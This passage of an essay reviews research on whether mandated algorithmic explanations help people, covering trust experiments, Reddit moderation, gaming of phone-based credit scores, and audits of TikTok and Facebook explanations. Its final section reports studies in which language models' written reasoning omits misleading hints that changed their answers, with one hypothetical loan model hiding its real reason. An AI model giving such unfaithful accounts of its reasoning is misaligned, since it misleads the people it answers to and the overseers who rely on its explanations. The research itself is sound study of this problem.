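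A company can make a letter explaining a decision sound reasonable without improving the decision, which is a problem for mandated explanations. Eiband and colleagues quote an earlier warning that a company might offer "an empty explanation as a psychological tool to soothe users".

### Trust in right and wrong answers

Extra trust can help or harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose people accept 60% of a system's correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice. Those who reject the advice decide for themselves and are right half the time. An explanation then raises acceptance to 75% for correct advice and 55% for wrong advice.

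If the system gives correct advice in 80 of 100 cases, people without the explanation accept it in 48 and get half of the other 32 right, which makes 64 correct decisions. In the 20 cases with wrong advice, they reject it 12 times and get 6 of those right, for a total of 70. The same calculation with the explanation gives 74.5.

The last column of the table shows what would happen if a different explanation raised acceptance of correct advice to 75% but cut acceptance of wrong advice to 25%.

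| System is right | Final accuracy, no explanation | Accepts 75% of correct, 55% of wrong advice | Accepts 75% of correct, 25% of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 70% | 74.5% | 77.5% |
| 50% of the time | 55% | 55% | 62.5% |
| 30% of the time | 45% | 42% | 52.5% |

The original explanation makes people accept 15 percentage points more advice in every row. Their decisions get better with the good system, get worse with the bad one, and stay equally good when the system is no better than they are. A researcher who recorded only how often people followed the system would miss these differences and report the same success each time.

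This follows from a formula. Let *p* be the system's accuracy, *q* the accuracy of people who decide for themselves, and *d* the increase in acceptance, which is the same for right and wrong advice. Final accuracy then changes by *d* × (*p* − *q*). With the 80% system, that is 0.15 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 4.5 percentage points. The formula assumes that people do equally well on cases the system gets right and cases it gets wrong, but in practice some cases are hard for both people and the system. Extra trust of this kind is useful only if the system is more accurate than the people it advises, and a message that simply asked people to trust the system would be just as useful if it raised acceptance by the same amount.

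Real experiments show much the same pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-examines one in which researchers set the AI's accuracy close to the participants'. Explanations improved people's decisions when the AI was right, worsened them when it was wrong, and made no detectable difference overall, as the formula predicts when *p* and *q* are equal. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people overrode fewer of the system's wrong recommendations when they were also shown the outcome it predicted. Other effects compensated, so accuracy stayed between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three groups. People also trusted a wrong answer in the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, where those who could see the pricing formula corrected an inflated price less.

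Lower trust is no improvement if people reject correct answers along with wrong ones. In *Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?*, Biessmann, Teubner and Schmidt paid 200 people to decide whether short texts were positive or negative, with help from an AI system. Some saw the words that had most influenced the system, some saw how confident it was, and some saw both. This information made people follow the system less often and, as a result, make more mistakes. Many of the system's correct answers came with low confidence scores, which led people to reject them. The participants were also poor at spotting wrong answers, and following bad predictions caused up to six times as many mistakes as ignoring good ones.

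There is some evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, people's tendency to accept wrong advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports experiments in which they did, though it acknowledges that earlier experiments had found no reduction. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offers a plausible account of why this is rare, arguing that an explanation improves decisions when it lets people verify the answer. If a lender's letter says a refused borrower missed a payment in March, she can check that against her bank statement, but she can't check whether missed payments deserve the weight the lender gives them.

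Researchers disagree about whether people more often accept bad advice or ignore good advice. The 2022 paper on overreliance calls accepting bad advice the most frequent error in experiments, while *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review that found ignoring good advice more common. If the review is right and the systems are good, even an explanation that raises trust in good and bad advice alike would often improve decisions, but it would harm the people whose cases the system gets wrong.

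### What the meta-analyses add

The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218) between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. The link is real but weak, with explainability accounting for about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the analysis did not test whether people trusted the systems that deserved it.

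Studies of how accurate people and AI are together come closer to answering that question. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (interval 0.45 to 0.61), so the average person with AI did better than about 70% of those without it. But in the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The same researchers had found this pattern in 2024 with mostly older kinds of AI.

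Vaccaro and colleagues found that experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This is the most encouraging result for explanations in the recent literature, but it has two limitations. They describe it as exploratory because it compares different experiments, and those with explanations may differ in other ways. The gain is also measured against people with no AI, so an explanation that merely persuaded people to accept more advice from a good system would increase it, as the first row of the invented example shows. Consistent with this, the gains were larger where the AI was better than the people.

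Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 74 studies from the 2024 analysis were told the right answer after each decision. When participants received explanations but not this feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Only ten studies gave any feedback, and none assigned it at random. The result still makes sense, because people who learn which answers were wrong can also learn to recognize the explanations that come with wrong answers.

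People rarely get this sort of feedback outside the laboratory. A doctor who uses a diagnostic system for years may learn when to doubt it, but a borrower sees only the decision on her own application. If the lender rejects her, it never finds out whether she would have repaid.

### Trust in a decision already made

In most of these experiments, people choose whether to take advice. People who receive a mandated explanation often have no such choice, because the bank or welfare office has already decided. Their trust in the explanation affects whether they accept the decision or challenge it.

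Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 30% of both groups would complain. A more reassuring letter then cuts that to 20% in both groups. In surveys, applicants would report more trust in the lender, and complaints would fall from 300 to 200. Ten of the people who no longer complain would have had a good case. A letter that helped applicants would lead more of the wrongly refused to complain and fewer of the others. The credit card experiment by Belton and colleagues could detect that difference, and it found that more detail about the algorithm made people worse at judging the decisions, on average.

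Higher trust can reflect a real benefit. People may stop ignoring a system that performs better than they do, or stop worrying about a decision that was correct. Trust may also rise because the algorithm itself has improved. Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, a summary of Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral thesis, says that public bodies often improve their algorithms because they have to show how they use them. But a survey of trust can't distinguish these cases from a lender's letter that merely reassures people. The lender writes the letter and benefits from fewer complaints whether or not the trust is warranted.

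## Do explanations change what people do?

Platforms and lenders have better evidence than surveys of trust because they record what people do after reading an explanation, such as whether a user breaks another rule or a borrower pays on time. But the law required hardly any of the explanations in these records. Reddit's moderators are mainly volunteers who explain when they choose to, the lender in a large credit experiment had joined a voluntary scheme, and researchers wrote the disclosures for an experiment in Kenya. People who explain by choice presumably want others to understand, so companies that explain only because they must may get weaker results.

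### What Reddit users do after a removal

Reddit consists of thousands of forums, each with its own rules and moderators. When moderators remove a post, they or their bots may add a message giving the reason. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined how these messages related to users' later behaviour in a sample of 32 million posts. Users who received an explanation were less likely to have another post removed, but they also posted less afterwards. According to the paper's abstract, explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots in reducing later removals.

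Moderators decide who gets an explanation, and this choice alone could produce the result. Suppose they remove 1,000 posts, half from newcomers who misread a rule and half from people who don't care about it. Whether or not they get an explanation, 20% of the newcomers and 60% of the others will have another post removed. If moderators send explanations to 400 of the newcomers but only 100 of the others, 28% of the people who got one will have another removal, compared with 52% of those who did not. A statistical model can correct for recorded factors, such as a user's past removals, but not for a moderator's sense that somebody meant well.

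*Balancing Acts*, by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu, covers a smaller sample of about 10,000 users and 99,000 posts in 40 subreddits. After having a post removed, users broke fewer rules and their posts earned more upvotes, Reddit's measure of approval. These effects were stronger when the user received an explanation or guidelines (Alsup, 2026, *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, University of Florida). Some of the improvement after any removal may be a return to normal, because a removed post is probably worse than its author's average. That would not account for the extra improvement after an explained removal, but moderators could have given explanations to users who were already more likely to improve.

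This choice matters less for bystanders, who see an explanation meant for someone else. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) studied about 4,800 people in each of two large subreddits, r/AskReddit and r/science, who had commented in June 2022 on a thread containing a removal explanation. They compared these bystanders with similar users who had not. Over the next six months, the bystanders' posting frequency rose by 0.453 more than the comparison group's in r/AskReddit, which the researchers interpret as roughly one extra post for 45% of people. In r/science the difference was only 0.025. Comments also made up a larger share of what bystanders posted. Bystanders did not get better at following the rules, judging by the share of their submissions that moderators removed, which hardly differed from the comparison group's (by 0.000 and 0.001).

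Even the extra activity may have nothing to do with explanations. Bystanders had to have commented in the subreddit in June, while comparison users only had to have posted there at some point in the previous six months. Some comparison users had probably stopped participating by June, which would make the bystanders look more active even if none of them had read the explanation. The researchers could see who commented on a thread but not who came back to it after the explanation appeared, so some bystanders may not have read it.

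The largest dataset contains only removals that came with an explanation, so it can't show whether explaining helps. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.8 million of these removals from 2021 to 2025, involving 9.3 million users. It scored users from 0 to 1 on self-censorship (a steep fall in posting), resistance (an unusually high rate of further removals) and compliance (neither). Users moderated by bots scored highest on compliance, 0.045 above those who heard from an individual moderator and 0.078 above those who heard from a shared moderator-team account. Longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, especially when the post was harmful or illegal, although most users in every group showed almost no resistance.

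Here too, bots and human moderators handled different cases. More than half of the bots' messages concerned account problems, such as an account that was too new, compared with less than a fifth of the messages from individual moderators and teams. A user whose account is too new counts as compliant after simply waiting, without having learned anything. The bots' advantage also appeared within each type of violation, but moderators may leave the clear cases to bots and handle the difficult ones themselves. They may also write their longest messages to the people most likely to argue. Zhou and colleagues accept that their data can't establish causes.

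### Guidance before posting

A randomised experiment avoids the problem, because chance decides who gets the message. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2025) reports one with 97,616 users in 33 subreddits that had volunteered. Two of the four researchers worked at Reddit. Moderators wrote rules that the software checked while a user was drafting a post. In r/AskReddit, for example, every title must end with a question mark. A user who left out the question mark saw a message explaining the rule and could not submit the post until she added it. The control group drafted posts without this guidance.

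Over 28 days, users with guidance submitted 13% fewer posts than the control group but had 5.8% more posts still up after 72 hours (p = 0.03). Automatic removals fell by 34.9% and reports from other users by 9.4%. The posts also received 28.6% more comments. Users did not become more active in other ways, and the number of posts that human moderators removed did not change significantly.

This is better evidence than any of the studies of removals, but it does not isolate the effect of the explanation. Some rules blocked the post as well as explaining what was wrong, and a user who can't submit a title without a question mark will add one whether or not she cares why. The benefit was also about the same for newcomers and long-standing users, though newcomers should have gained more if people had mainly been learning unfamiliar rules. The guidance may have caught mistakes, as a spelling checker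 does, more than it taught people the rules. That would fit the lack of change in removals by human moderators, since these more often involve judgement.

Timing probably matters too. A user who sees a message while drafting can fix the post right away, but an explanation after a removal helps only if she posts again. Most mandated individual explanations arrive after the decision. Reddit's users also saw the message without asking for it, while Blendle's readers had to look for the reasons.

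### When people adjust to a scoring rule

Someone who learns how a system scores her can change the behaviour it measures. This is an improvement if the change also affects what the system is meant to predict, and gaming if it affects only the score. For example, a lender's model is meant to predict repayment. A borrower who starts paying her bills on time becomes more likely to repay. If she instead sends fewer text messages because the model penalises them, her score rises but she is no more likely to repay.

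Some cases are harder to classify. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed qualifying for bigger loans among their top five reasons for saving in mobile money accounts. Saving makes default less likely if the money stays in the account, but not if people only pass it through to look creditworthy. The Reddit results are ambiguous for the same reason. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha warn that removal explanations may give users clues about how to avoid moderation, so fewer removals could mean that people are following the rules or that they have learned to get past the filter.

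Many Kenyans borrow through apps that score them on how they use their phones. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a similar app to test what happens when people know the scoring rule. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and offered them weekly rewards, for example up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if their phone use led the app to predict that they had a high income. Some participants knew only which trait the app was predicting. Others also saw how much each action was worth and had a calculator for their earnings. Under the standard rule for income, each outgoing call added about 0.6 US cents to the reward and each outgoing text subtracted about 0.4.

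Participants who did not know the rule were poor at guessing it. Across all the targets, 39% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75% among those who had seen it. Many of these estimates are imprecise, but the effect on accuracy is clearer. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing what the app paid people with what it should have paid them given their real characteristics.

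| | Typical error, rule secret | Typical error, rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rule designed to withstand gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure made the standard rule's errors 23% larger. A lender that disclosed the gaming-resistant rule instead would do only 9.3% worse than one that kept the standard rule secret.

To design the resistant rule, Björkegren and colleagues first paid people to change one behaviour at a time, to measure how easily each one shifts. In their model, a person changes a behaviour by *β*/*c*, where *β* is the rule's weight on that behaviour (what it pays per action) and *c* is how hard the behaviour is to change. They estimated *c* at 0.48 for outgoing calls and 0.035 for outgoing texts. The standard income rule should therefore lead a typical person to make 0.625/0.48, or about 1.3, more calls a week and send 0.395/0.035, or about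 11, fewer texts. They then chose the weights that would fit best after these shifts, whereas a standard statistical method chooses those that best fit people's ordinary behaviour. This lowered the weight on calls only slightly, to 0.54, but cut the weight on texts by almost three-quarters.

Gaming does not always make a rule less accurate. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), points out that if everyone could change their behaviour equally easily, a lender could allow for the same shift in every application. People would still waste effort, but the rule would separate applicants as well as before. Accuracy falls when some people can change their behaviour more easily than others. In Nairobi, people at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as people at the 10th, and those who described themselves as good with technology had a small advantage.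 If a real lender's rule were gamed in the same way, disclosure would shift some credit from people who are good risks to those who can more easily game the rule.

The 23% figure is probably higher than an ordinary legal notice would produce, because these participants got a calculator and a price for every action, far more than the short account the European Court of Justice asks for. But a real borrower may have more at stake and more time to experiment. Secrecy does not prevent gaming. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a fraudster who worked out a lender's rule with 30 SIM cards and took $30,000 in a day.

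### Borrowers who saw their credit scores

*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) found a modest improvement in the financial behavior of American borrowers. In 2015, the student lender Sallie Mae began to show customers a web page with their FICO score, which many American lenders use to judge applicants. The page also gave two main reasons for the score, such as a short credit history or an overdue account. All 406,994 borrowers in the experiment could log in to see the page, but the researchers randomly selected about 90% of them to receive emails saying that the score was available. In the first year, 32% of those selected viewed the page, compared with 24% of the others.

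After a year, borrowers in the email group were 0.7 percentage points less likely to have a payment at least 30 days overdue, a relative reduction of 4%. Their average score was 0.7 points higher. These effects are small partly because the emails led only eight more people in every hundred to look at the page. If the emails worked only by getting those people to look, looking made a late payment about 9 percentage points less likely and raised the score by 8.2 points. These estimates are too high if the emails also reminded some people to pay.

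The change counts as improvement rather than gaming because more borrowers kept up with their payments. The reasons may have contributed little. Borrowers saw the score and the reasons together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but the researchers present evidence that the reasons alone don't explain the result. In a later survey, people in the email group were less likely to overestimate their scores, but they were no better at identifying what would improve their credit. The most likely explanation is that some borrowers learned their credit was worse than they had thought. Adverse action notices rely on similar reasons, so this experiment gives only limited support for them.

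Disclosures required by law have a weaker record in the research that Homonoff and colleagues review. A 2009 American law made credit card companies tell customers the monthly payment that would clear their balance in three years, and this hardly changed payments overall. That disclosure describes a debt, not an algorithm's decision, but the result suggests that good results from a voluntary scheme may not carry over to a notice that every lender has to send.

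### Contesting decisions and changing settings

An explanation may also lead people to challenge a decision. Under the DSA, a statement of reasons must explain how to contest a removal. Platforms must offer a free complaints procedure, and users can take the dispute to an independent body. Platforms must also publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse.

These figures can show whether people use the procedure, but not whether the statements of reasons led them to do so. Nearly everyone whose post a platform removes should receive a statement, so there is no comparable group without one. A high reversal rate is also hard to interpret, because the platform may be making many mistakes or the statements may be helping people with good cases to recognise them. To distinguish these possibilities, a platform would have to vary the statements at random and have someone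 independent judge a sample of removals, including those nobody appealed.

The benefit of a better explanation also depends on how often appeals succeed. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts, and clearer statements raise the number of appeals from 20 to 40. The 20 extra appeals lead to 16 more restored posts if reviewers grant 80% of appeals, but only two if they grant 10%. Some users may give up before appealing. In the analysis by Zhou and colleagues, users were most likely to cut back sharply on posting after a message from a shared team account. The researchers suggest that such an account makes an appeal feel impossible, although they did not measure appeals.

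Settings are the other way to act on an explanation. TikTok's For You feed, its main stream of recommended videos, depends heavily on what a person watches. The company's advice for shaping the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app", but it also offers a "Not Interested" button. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the button with automated accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They had accounts watch videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting until the feed filled up with them. They then copied each account's history to new accounts to compare different reactions to the same starting point.

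The "Not Interested" button reduced videos on an unwanted topic while accounts kept using it. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was about the same as for accounts with no interest in cooking. But people may never find the button, which appears only in the "Share" menu or after a long press on the video.

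In the final stage, some accounts stopped pressing the button and watched the topic again whenever it came up. In 5 of 15 runs, they soon received significantly more of it than matching accounts that kept pressing. Among accounts that had only skipped the videos, this happened in 11 of 15 runs. Later viewing could therefore override the button, though its effect did not simply wear off with time. This is reasonable if someone has become interested in cooking again. But someone trying to stop gambling might want her earlier instruction to hold just when she starts watching betting videos again, although betting returned in only one of its five runs.

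This experiment used automated accounts, which behave more consistently than real people, and it did not test explanations. Its results still show how little a user could do with an explanation. Suppose a user understood from TikTok's explanation, which Article 27 of the DSA requires, that what she watches largely determines what she sees. To get rid of the betting videos, she would still have to find the hidden button, press it repeatedly and resist watching the next betting video.

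## Are the explanations accurate, and can an outsider check them?

TikTok also gives a few short reasons for recommending individual videos, which users can read by tapping "Why this video?" in the "Share" menu. When the feature launched, Social Media Today noted that TikTok said only that the reasons "may include" the ones listed. A user can rarely judge whether a listed reason is accurate. If TikTok says she commented on similar videos, she may well have done so, but she can't tell whether that affected the recommendation.

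Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, avoided this problem by using automated accounts, since they knew everything those accounts had done. They compared TikTok's explanations with the accounts' behaviour and with the data attached to each video. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account, which had never posted a comment. TikTok also always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", which are more likely to be true but apply equally to millions of other people.

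The figure of 34% may be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests of what shapes the feed and found significant changes after three years. It also found signs that TikTok's recommender sometimes ignored the likes and follows of test accounts. Automated accounts may therefore be a poor guide to how TikTok treats real people, but a statement about non-existent comments would still be false. No one seems to have published a repeat of the audit of the explanations themselves.

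### Facebook's reasons for showing an advertisement

In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested Facebook's ad explanations by buying ads themselves. They recruited 35 people, mostly colleagues and relatives, to install a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations for them. They then bought 135 ad campaigns aimed at these people, 96 of which reached at least one of them. This let them compare Facebook's explanations with the targeting criteria they had chosen.

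Facebook never named more than one of the chosen criteria, even when the researchers had used two or three and the user met them all. When the criteria were of the same kind, Facebook always named the most common one. For example, if an advertiser targeted people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the explanation would mention only video games, even though the rarer interest better explains why this person saw the advertisement.

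When an advertiser combined criteria of different kinds, Facebook's explanation gave demographic facts priority over interests, and interests priority over behaviour. Facebook classed "multicultural affinity" as behaviour and education as demographic, so the explanation for an ad that targeted both would mention only education. This order held in every experiment, though there were only a few for each combination.

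Some explanations also named criteria that nobody had chosen. In 65 campaigns the researchers specified no location, yet in every explanation Facebook told users that the advertiser might want to reach people living in or near a particular place, which was always the user's own location. Andreou and colleagues call these explanations misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook had written that there "may be other reasons". TikTok's "may include" also makes it harder to call an explanation incorrect when it gives a false reason.

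Facebook's explanations covered only the advertiser's choices. They left out how Facebook picked one advertisement over its competitors, and this gap has grown as Meta, Facebook's owner, has taken over more of the targeting. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) studied the explanations after Meta introduced AI tools that find an audience, so advertisers no longer have to specify one. They collected 3,868 advertisements from 201 American Facebook users. Among advertisements for local services or events, 67% gave only generic reasons, such as the advertiser wanting to reach adults in the United States.

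That may be a truthful account of what the advertiser asked for, but it doesn't explain why a clinic's advertisement reached someone who lived nearby, if Meta's software made that choice. Castleman and Korolova could not see which advertisements had used the AI tools, so their account of the cause is a hypothesis. They also asked some participants to tell Facebook to show fewer advertisements about parenting or weight control. This produced no statistically significant reduction relative to a comparison group, though the groups were small enough to miss a modest effect. Most of the explanations for the unwanted advertisements that kept appearing were generic and didn't indicate what else users could change.

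Both Facebook studies concern explanations that the company offered voluntarily. Article 26 of the DSA now requires platforms in the EU to give "meaningful information about the main parameters" that determine who sees an advertisement. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes an explanation that lists the user's location, her seniority, and her employer's size and growth rate, but does not show how any of them mattered. Even if such a list is accurate, it may not help her understand why she saw the advertisement.

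### Two accurate reasons for one refusal

TikTok's statement about comments was false, and anyone who knew the account's history could show it. Other explanations are harder to judge because several different ones can be true. American credit law openly allows for this. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on Regulation B, lets lenders that use a scoring system choose how to identify the main reasons for a refusal. A lender may compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. It then names the factors on which she fell furthest below that group's average. Any other method that gives substantially similar results is also acceptable.

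Suppose a lender awards points for income, account age and credit use, and requires 65 to pass. An applicant scores 20, 10 and 15, a total of 45.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 5 | 32 | **12** |
| Account age | 10 | 22 | **12** | 15 | 5 |
| Credit use | 15 | 20 | 5 | 18 | 3 |

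The applicant's main problem is the age of her account when the lender compares her with people who barely passed, but it is her income when the lender compares her with everyone who applied. Both reasons are accurate, and the lender used the same model, data and arithmetic to produce them.

They would lead her to do different things. If she thinks the problem is her account, she may wait a few years, and if she thinks it is her income, she may look for better-paid work. Neither change alone would be enough, because she is 20 points short of the pass mark and making up the largest shortfall in either comparison would gain her only 12.

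The commentary does limit what lenders can say. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender may not leave out a principal reason. It also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. This lender uses only three factors, so it could list them all. If a model used dozens, the comparison group would determine which four appeared in the letter, so the ban on leaving out a principal reason does not settle which reasons are principal. A lender also does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short, and the commentary does not require it to name the comparison group.

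When the Federal Reserve (1999) proposed changes to Regulation B, it said the purposes of these notices were to help people fix credit problems and to help detect unlawful discrimination. The choice of comparison affects both purposes. A rule about account age might particularly disadvantage young people and recent immigrants, so a letter that named it could prompt questions about discrimination that a letter naming income probably would not.

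### How a provider can choose a convenient explanation

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that the value of an explanation depends on whether the people giving and receiving it want the same thing. A company that builds software to help doctors detect skin cancer wants the doctors to understand it. A bank that has refused a loan has less reason to be helpful, because the applicant may use the explanation against it.

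The paper covers complex models whose decisions a second program explains afterward. It argues that such a model generally has no single true reason for a decision. Suppose a lender refuses only people who have both a low income and a new account. A refused applicant would have passed with either a higher income or an older account. No calculation can establish what share of the refusal was really due to each, because every method of dividing it relies on an assumption that somebody has to choose.

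The provider makes that choice at several points, and Bordt and colleagues give examples, most of them from real datasets, of how much each one can matter:

1. It chooses the model. Two types of model agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes, but could give different reasons even where they agreed.
2. It chooses the explanation method. The researchers applied four common methods to the same decision by the same model, which used 12 facts about a person. One method gave the first fact a large influence, while another ranked the ninth highest.
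3. It chooses the method's settings. Some explanations describe a change that would have led to a different result, and the provider decides what counts as a small change. In a German credit dataset, a typical complex model allowed more than 100 explanations of this kind for each person.
4. It sometimes chooses a comparison group. In a simple invented case, switching from one group of people to the whole population moved almost all the influence from one fact to another.

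A lender with three suitable models, four explanation methods, five settings for each method and two comparison groups could produce 120 explanations of one refusal. Many would be similar, but if a few left out an embarrassing factor, the lender could send one of those and defend each choice behind it. The lender could also choose a method in advance because its explanations tended to cause less trouble.

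Bordt and colleagues show that lenders have an opportunity to do this, but not whether or how often they take it, and Regulation B gives American lenders less freedom than these experiments assume. Bordt and colleagues suggest that simpler models would be harder to manipulate, though they know of no research that tests this. The points system above is about as simple as a model can be, and it still produced two main reasons. However, the lender could show the applicant the whole table, which would let her see both.

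### Why one person can't expose a false explanation

A dishonest provider could go further and give a reason that played no part in the decision. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare this to a nightclub doorman who turns people away because of their skin colour but says the reason is their shoes. They prove that a person who sees only her own case can't detect the lie.

Suppose a lender refuses a 62-year-old because of her age but tells her that it requires an income of $35,000. She earns $30,000, so she can confirm that her income is below the stated minimum, but she can't see that the lender accepts 45-year-olds who earn the same amount.

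The proof shows that such a cover story always exists. Every possible rule that ignores age can be paired with its opposite, which reverses the decision for every applicant. Exactly one rule in each pair refuses this woman, so half of all age-blind rules fit her case, and the lender can present any of them as its reason.

In the Vienna case, CK could tell that something was wrong because the information the agency sent her contradicted the refusal. A provider could avoid this by keeping its explanation consistent with the decision. A reasonable-sounding explanation also doesn't show that a model works. Bordt and colleagues trained a model to classify breast tumours with 96% accuracy, then trained the same type of model on random labels, which taught it nothing useful. The explanations for the two models were hard to tell apart. People may trust such explanations anyway, as the experiments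 with empty explanations showed.

An outsider can expose an explanation that hides the use of a forbidden fact by finding two people who are alike in every legitimate respect but get different decisions. Any model that bases decisions on a forbidden fact must produce at least one such pair, but finding it can take a lot of work, as Le Merrer and Trédan showed with models trained on German credit data. They chose four facts that a lender would want to hide: employment, age, foreign status, and sex combined with marital status. When they replaced all four in real applicants' profiles with those of other applicants, the decision changed in 4.25% of cases, compared with 0.27% when they replaced only sex and marital status.

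These rates determine how many pairs an investigator needs. If a share *p* of pairs reveals the problem, the chance that *n* random pairs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Getting that chance below 1% takes 107 pairs at the higher rate and 1,704 at the lower one. Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555 pairs for 99% confidence, but at their measured rates those numbers give 99.9%. Either way, a refused borrower can't submit that many applications, and the lender could block her if she tried.

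### What further access would allow

The more an outsider can see, the more of this she can check.

| What the outsider has | What she can find out |
|---|---|
| One explanation | Whether it fits that person's data and decision |
| Many people's data, decisions and explanations | Whether similar people got different decisions, if the collection contains enough similar people |
| The ability to submit invented cases | Which facts change a decision, whether the explanation mentions them, and how results differ between groups |
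| The code, training data and settings as well | How the provider produced its explanations, and whether other reasonable choices would give different reasons |

An outsider's ability to check an explanation depends most on being able to submit invented cases. An examiner could change an applicant's age from 62 to 45, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changed. She would not need the code, but she would need some assurance that she was testing the same system the lender uses on its customers.

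Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with this access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. That is good advice for finding discrimination, because a lender has no incentive to send explanations that reveal it. But someone also has to check the letters, because applicants act on the reasons they receive and American law requires those reasons to be accurate.

Even with complete access, the examiner could not identify one correct explanation where several are defensible. She could find out that the lender compared applicants with the whole population and that another comparison would have produced different letters, but she could not prove the lender's choice wrong. A regulator could reduce the problem by prescribing one comparison for every lender. A letter would then be accurate if it followed the prescribed method, and an examiner could check it by repeating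 the calculation. The formula and comparison scores that the Vienna court's expert wanted from the credit agency would have made much of that check possible.

### When a language model explains itself

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write its own explanation. Many recent models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. The text can omit what led the model to its answer, even though it reads like a record of how the model got there. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical case in which someone adds a misleading hint to a question and the model switches to the hinted answer, but the written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

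Researchers use hints to measure the accuracy of a model's stated reasoning. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, they infer that the hint influenced it and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

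Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale left out the hint in 10.1% of its influenced answers, the lowest rate, and Seed-1.6-Flash did so in 60.3%, the highest. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

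How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user in only 53.9% of cases, the second-lowest rate of any type. At a bank, if a loan officer added a note that an applicant seemed unreliable, a model might refuse the loan because of the note but cite only the applicant's income in its explanation.

The results also depend on which text the researchers read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) took 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer and searched both the reasoning and the final answer for references to the hint.

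| Where the hint appeared | Share of influenced cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

About 12% of cases had no reference to the hint in either the reasoning or the answer, and 67% had none in the answer. The 12% figure probably understates how often the hint's influence goes undisclosed, because the text can mention a hint without stating that the model followed it. The 67% figure is more relevant to anyone who receives a letter written by a language model, unless the company also sends the reasoning.

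Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. The 50-point gap between the best and worst models is too large to explain this way. DeepSeek's newer model did much better than DeepSeek-R1 did in the 2025 study, but part of the improvement may come from differences in how the two studies judged answers. None of these tests covers the leading closed models of late 2026, which are much newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

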